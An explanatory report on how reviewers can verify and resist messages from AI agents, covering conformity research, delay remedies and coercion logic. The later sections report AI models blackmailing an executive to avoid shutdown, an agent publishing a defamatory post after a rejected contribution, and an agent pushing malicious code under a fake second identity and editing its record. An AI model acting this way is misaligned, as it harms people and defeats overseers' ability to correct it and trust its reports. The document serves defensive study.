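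Solomon Asch's *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955) describes experiments that measured how often people go along with an answer they can see is wrong. A student had to say which of three lines was as long as another, after several actors had all named the same wrong one. Students gave the wrong answer 36.8% of the time, though people working alone made almost no mistakes. When one actor gave the correct answer, errors fell to about a quarter of that level. When students wrote their answers privately, errors fell by about two thirds. This supports the rule that reviewers write down their verdicts before they talk.

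Asch also found that students rarely gave in to a single opponent. His results therefore explain pressure from a whole team better than pressure between two equals. Deference within a pair is more likely to come from rank. Critics have questioned how general Asch's majority effect is. When Stephen Perrin and Christopher Spencer (1980) tested British students of science and engineering, only one answer in 396 followed the majority. But Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader (2023) found an error rate of 33% in Switzerland, so the effect has not disappeared.

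In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, an experimenter ordered volunteers to give a man what seemed to be increasingly strong electric shocks. In the standard version, 26 of 40 volunteers continued to the maximum. In a variation where two actors posing as fellow volunteers refused to go on, only four of 40 did. The actors showed the volunteers that they could refuse but gave them no new information about the shocks.

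These numbers are weaker evidence for this effect than they appear. Gina Perry and colleagues (2020) found in Milgram's unpublished records that people who believed the shocks were real were less likely to obey, so some of the obedient volunteers may have realized the shocks were fake. Jerry Burger (2009) ran a milder version that stopped everyone at 150 volts. In the basic condition, 70% were willing to continue, compared with 63% of those who first watched another person refuse, which was not a significant difference. An office can't count on one objection to change a colleague's mind. It is safer to let the objection stop the action by itself, as the written rule does.

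### Which remedies have evidence behind them

A fixed delay removes the hurry, but people also need useful information to check while they wait. Melanie Volkamer and colleagues (2017) tested TORPEDO, an email add-on that blocks a link for a few seconds and displays its real address with the domain highlighted. People who used it recognised 85% of phishing emails, compared with 43% of those who had only the usual display at the bottom of the window. It is unclear from the study how much of the difference came from the delay. The question in Hawaii also made the officer pause, but it didn't help because it gave him no new information.

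Reviewers most need a standing right to refuse when a message appears to come from their boss. The hospital and shock experiments make it plausible that people refuse more often when they know they may, though neither tested a written promise. The promise should be that nobody will suffer for stopping a message that turns out to be genuine. Settling some answers in advance, such as "we never send keys", also helps. In Yan's experiment, participants in one group could set standing rules for four kinds of action, but they chose "ask me each time" for 114 of the 140 rules. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked.

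Rehearsals need to cover what people find difficult. The Hawaii agency had completed its missile drill 26 times, according to Oliveira, but the checklist had no procedure for correcting a false alert. Wiley adds that the state ran unusually many drills without notice, which made a mistake more likely. An office could practise phoning a supplier back, refusing a director's request and reversing a mistaken approval. It should use test accounts, tell the supervisors beforehand and leave out any phrase reserved for real emergencies. Hydari and colleagues found some support for practising actions instead of memorising warning signs. Training pages that urged people to report suspicious emails largely removed the tendency to click again, while pages that marked the clues in the email slightly strengthened it.

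Giving reviewers fewer, more important checks is sensible but not enough. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans its agent proposes, compared with 3% of single permission requests. They may read plans more carefully, or they may have more opinions about them. Yan's standing rules cut the average number of requests from 18.0 to 10.9, but people with these rules blocked unrequested actions at a rate 20 percentage points lower than people who decided every time. The designs differed in other ways too, so the smaller number of requests may not have been the cause. Requests should also state the effect of an action, such as "this deletes the customer list", and not just the command.

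Offices also need a fast route for real emergencies, and that route must authenticate the sender as strictly as the normal one. Otherwise a forger only has to claim an emergency to get an easier check. Offices should make the route fast by preparing for it, such as by naming a deputy for each reviewer and agreeing on phone numbers or single-use words beforehand. They also need to prepare for corrections. The FCC advises agencies to correct a false alert over the systems that carried it, and Hawaii now keeps a correction message ready. Similarly, an office should know whom to phone at the bank to recall a payment.

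### What a delay costs when the message is real

Hawaii's officials had told residents to expect 12 to 15 minutes' warning of a missile. If a second officer takes one minute to confirm a real alert, people lose up to a twelfth of the time they have to find shelter. That delay is probably justified for an alert to a whole state, but a ten-minute check would make the warning nearly useless.

Most offices have more time, but delays add up. If a firm receives 1,000 genuine notices a year and holds each for half an hour, the delays total 500 hours. If only 40 of them ask for money, keys or wider access, holding just those reduces the total to 20 hours and still covers the requests that could do serious damage.

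A delay also gives a real attacker more time. If a developer correctly warns that someone has stolen a firm's key, the thief can keep using it while reviewers check the warning. The reviewers should replace the key at once, a precaution the written rule allows, and delay only what the message asks them to do.

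## Threats and persuasion from real AI systems

Delaying and checking protect people from a forger who has only the message, but protect them less from a sender who also has the means to do harm. If the accounting agent from the constructed cases threatens to publish the customer list and has the list, checking confirms that the threat is real but doesn't stop the agent from carrying it out.

### Whether verification defeats coercion

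The argument that verification protects people from coercion has three steps:

1. A threat works only if its target believes it.
2. Verification exposes false threats.
3. Therefore, verification defeats coercion.

The third step doesn't follow from the first two, because neither covers true threats. Together they support only the narrower claim that verification defeats false threats.

The first step also needs correcting, because a threat can work on someone who thinks it is probably empty. Let *q* be the chance that the harm happens if the target refuses, *r* the chance that it happens even if the target complies, *H* the size of the harm and *C* the cost of complying. Looking only at costs, complying is better when (*q* − *r*) × *H* > *C*. Suppose a leak of the customer list would cost the firm $200,000, and restoring the agent's access to the payment system would cost $20,000 in expected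 losses:

```
before any check:            (0.30 − 0.05) × 200,000 =  50,000   comply
a hoaxer without the list:   (0.00 − 0.00) × 200,000 =       0   refuse
the agent, with the list:    (0.90 − 0.05) × 200,000 = 170,000   comply
agent cut off in time:       (0.05 − 0.00) × 200,000 =  10,000   refuse
```

At the start, the manager thinks the threat is probably empty, but a 30% chance that it is real is enough to make complying look better than refusing. The pressure disappears if the check exposes a hoax, but more than triples if it confirms the threat. In the last line, the manager can refuse because the check showed which agent was responsible, and the firm has cut off that agent's access to the list and to outgoing email.

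*r* matters as much as *q* because an agent that keeps its copy of the list can repeat the threat after the manager complies. If complying lowers the chance of a leak only from 90% to 85%, it reduces the expected loss by $10,000 but costs $20,000, so the manager should refuse even though the threat is real.

The second step is true only of some false threats:

| Who is behind the threat | What a check can find | What happens to the threat |
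|---|---|---|
| A stranger without the list, posing as the agent | The agent never sent the email | It collapses |
| A thief with a copy of the list, posing as the agent | The agent never sent the email | It remains, because the thief can publish |
| The agent, without the list | The agent sent the email but never had the list | It collapses |
| The agent, with the list, but it would not publish | The agent sent the email and has the list | It remains |
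| The agent, with the list, and it would publish | The agent sent the email and has the list | It remains |

Checking the sender's name gives the same result in the first two rows, so the manager also has to find out who has the list. No reviewer can tell the last two rows apart, because records show what an agent has done and what it can reach, but not what it will do next.

### Anthropic's blackmail experiments

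Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025) produced threats of this kind in an experiment. It gave language models control of an email account at a fictional company. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Nobody told the models to make threats, but many threatened in messages to the executive to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did this in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Verifying the message would not have helped the executive, because the model knew about the affair and could email other people about it.

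The experiment is open to criticism because the researchers placed the secret next to the shutdown notice and left the model few other ways to keep running. Anthropic called the scenarios contrived and extremely unlikely, according to the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), but argued that a stress test should find failures before they occur in real use. In another version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was in a test. This counts against the idea that the model was only playing along, although a model's written reasoning may not show what drives its behaviour.

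The 2025 rates don't describe current models. Anthropic reported in 2026 that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had used blackmail in this test. The scenario is now well known, so newer models may recognise it. The result also doesn't cover other ways of pressuring people.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Eight months after Anthropic's study, a real agent attacked Scott Shambaugh, who wrote the post in the AI Incident Database. As a volunteer maintainer, Shambaugh helps decide which changes enter matplotlib, a code library for drawing charts that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. In February 2026, the agent, called MJ Rathbun, which ran on OpenClaw, proposed a change to the library. Shambaugh closed the proposal because matplotlib requires every contribution to involve a human who understands the code.

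The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice, insecurity and fear of competition. It had searched the web for personal information about him and presented invented details as facts. It also posted a link in the discussion of its code and wrote, "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

This was coercive pressure, but the agent never made a threat that Shambaugh could have checked. It published the attack first and used it to press for acceptance of the code. Shambaugh already knew that an AI agent had written the post. According to his third post, also in the AI Incident Database, this spared him the fear of an obsessive person who might attack him physically, but it didn't reduce the damage to his reputation.

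The attack didn't get the code accepted, and Shambaugh at first called it "ineffectual". The maintainers later decided that they wouldn't have accepted the code from anyone, because the improvement was too fragile and depended too much on the machine running the code. But the post did persuade some readers. In a follow-up to *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh informally estimated that about a quarter of the comments he had seen sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog. He believes that publishing his own account within a day kept the agent's version from taking hold. The agent apologised but left the attack online and went on proposing changes to other projects.

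Nobody knew who ran the agent, so Shambaugh required anyone who claimed to run it to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. A match would prove that the person controlled the account, but not what instructions the agent had received.

An anonymous operator came forward about a week after the attack. In the account quoted in Shambaugh's fourth post, copied in the AI Incident Database, the operator called the project a "social experiment". They said they had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work, and had mostly sent it replies of five to ten words. They denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand. When the agent reported the angry reactions, they told it only "you should act more professional". They didn't explain why they kept it running for six more days.

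The operator also shared the file that set the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down", but also an instruction not to be an asshole. The agent could edit the file, and the operator didn't know when some of the lines had appeared.

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an AI. The agent was active for 59 hours without a long break and published the attack eight hours into that period, which suggests automation but doesn't show whose idea the attack was. The operator's account remains unverified because outsiders can see only the agent's GitHub activity logs. The operator also switched between models from several companies, so no single developer could have seen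 everything the agent was doing.

### Fake identities in a British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in ten of those runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, so the results don't show how often models would take such actions in ordinary use.

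In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to myNetwork, an open-source project unrelated to the test. Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, noticed the code and posted a warning. The agent denied it and then joined the discussion under a second name, posing as a German engineer who had found the code harmless. NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student*, a syndicated Reuters report, quotes Demir saying the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone".

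Demir asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot to assess the code. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) adds that he ran it in an isolated environment. Both checks confirmed his warning, and the maintainer rejected the code for security reasons. Running the code was the stronger check, because the chatbot and Mythos 5 are both Claude models and might have shared blind spots.

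Demir believed he was arguing with a human hacker, but this mistake did no harm because he judged the code by what it did. Checking identities could also have helped, since the two accounts that seemed to be two people agreeing belonged to one agent. A project that accepted code after two approvals might have counted the same opinion twice.

AISI found no real-world harm, but warned that in several cases human vigilance had only narrowly prevented it. According to the technical report that Willison quotes, AISI was also unsure how far the model understood that it was dealing with real people. AISI and Anthropic published further analyses in October. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model continued even after it was told that its targets were real, and that Anthropic called the episode "a serious failure of alignment".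 Anthropic replayed the situation with newer models, which began the same attack far less often.

The instructions may have contributed, because in some runs they wrongly ruled out the intended solution. But AISI found similar behaviour in some runs with correct instructions.

### AI against expert persuaders

Demir had evidence he could test, but many reviewers have only the sender's arguments, and a language model can produce a large number of them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

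In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject. The human persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

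| Human persuaders | Number | Shift compared with control, points | AI's lead, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last lead comes from comparing the coached debaters with the AI in their own experiment, and the others come from pooled results. In coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. They then made more factual claims, but their gain in persuasiveness was not statistically significant.

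The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

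The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with the control group, canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The AI's effects faded over time. When the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again five to ten months later, its effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

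The result gives reviewers a reason not to argue with a sender to decide whether a message is genuine. If checking a claim takes three minutes, checking 37 of them takes almost two hours, and the AI can write more in the meantime. A reviewer would remove much of that advantage by asking for one short statement, ending the exchange and checking the statement elsewhere. The AI could still do harm, because even the slowed-down version was as persuasive as the coached debaters.

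Hackenburg and colleagues did not test requests for passwords or payments. Their participants had no duty to resist and no rule about what to refuse, and a shift of 13 points on a scale is different from handing over a key. Each participant also talked with the persuader alone, so the study can't show whether a pair would resist better. Two reviewers who read the same long conversation might accept the same false claims. Keeping one of them out of the conversation would avoid that, but this is an inference from how independent checks work, not something the experiments tested.

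### Responding to a threat that is real

A reviewer who has confirmed a threat should judge the demand separately. The reviewer can write down whether the agent sent the message and whether the firm would do what it asks if there were no threat. For the accounting agent's email, the first answer is yes and the second is no. Answering the questions separately prevents the manager from dismissing the email as a hoax or complying because it is authentic. This advice rests on logic, but Demir's experience fits it, since he judged the code correctly even though he was wrong about who had sent it.

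The firm still faces the danger after it refuses the demand. It can cut off the agent's access and prepare to warn its customers. A rule against ever complying would be too strict, because some threats put people's lives at risk and some demands are easy to meet and reverse. Refusing may discourage later threats from a sender that responds to incentives, but an agent like MJ Rathbun may attack without waiting for an answer.

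Some indirect evidence supports the advice not to negotiate alone. Hackenburg and colleagues show that a person in a text conversation with an AI is at a disadvantage, but not that bringing a colleague solves the problem. The colleague is probably most useful outside the conversation, comparing the sender's claims with the firm's own records. The written review rule is stricter because it forbids any reply until two reviewers have accepted the message. Under that rule, nobody answers a threat unless the firm decides together to do so.

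Telling a colleague at once gives the firm more time to contain the threat. AISI's security monitoring raised an alert on the morning of 28 July, the responsible team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and AISI had stopped all the runs within an hour. The people who got the alert could switch the agents off, which Shambaugh could not do. The hospital experiments on obedience also weakly suggest that people refuse more readily when they can consult others. The case for telling a colleague about blackmail over a secret rests mostly on reasoning. If the executive in Anthropic's scenario had told a colleague, his wife might still have learned of the affair, but someone else could have disconnected the model.

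The real cases give good reason to keep the record. The agent in AISI's test edited its earlier activity to look harmless once someone challenged it, so a copy made later might have missed the evidence. Reuters could corroborate Demir's story because archived messages and emails still existed. Shambaugh asked GitHub to preserve the agent's account, and its activity data let him reconstruct the 59 hours. The record should include the original message, the times, the account names and anything the recipient did in response. If a threat has private material attached, the recipient should store the copy where only those handling the case can open it.

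Reporting also worked in AISI's case. Demir's public warning reached the maintainer before the code went in, and GitHub suspended the fake accounts. These successes don't show how often reporting works. A report needs to go to someone who can act on it. For an office agent, that is usually the operator, who can withdraw its access. A developer can investigate a model running on its own servers, and a website can remove an account. The police are the right contact when someone's safety is at risk. The person who received the message should contact any of them through a separate channel, because an agent that can invent an engineer could also fake a support desk.
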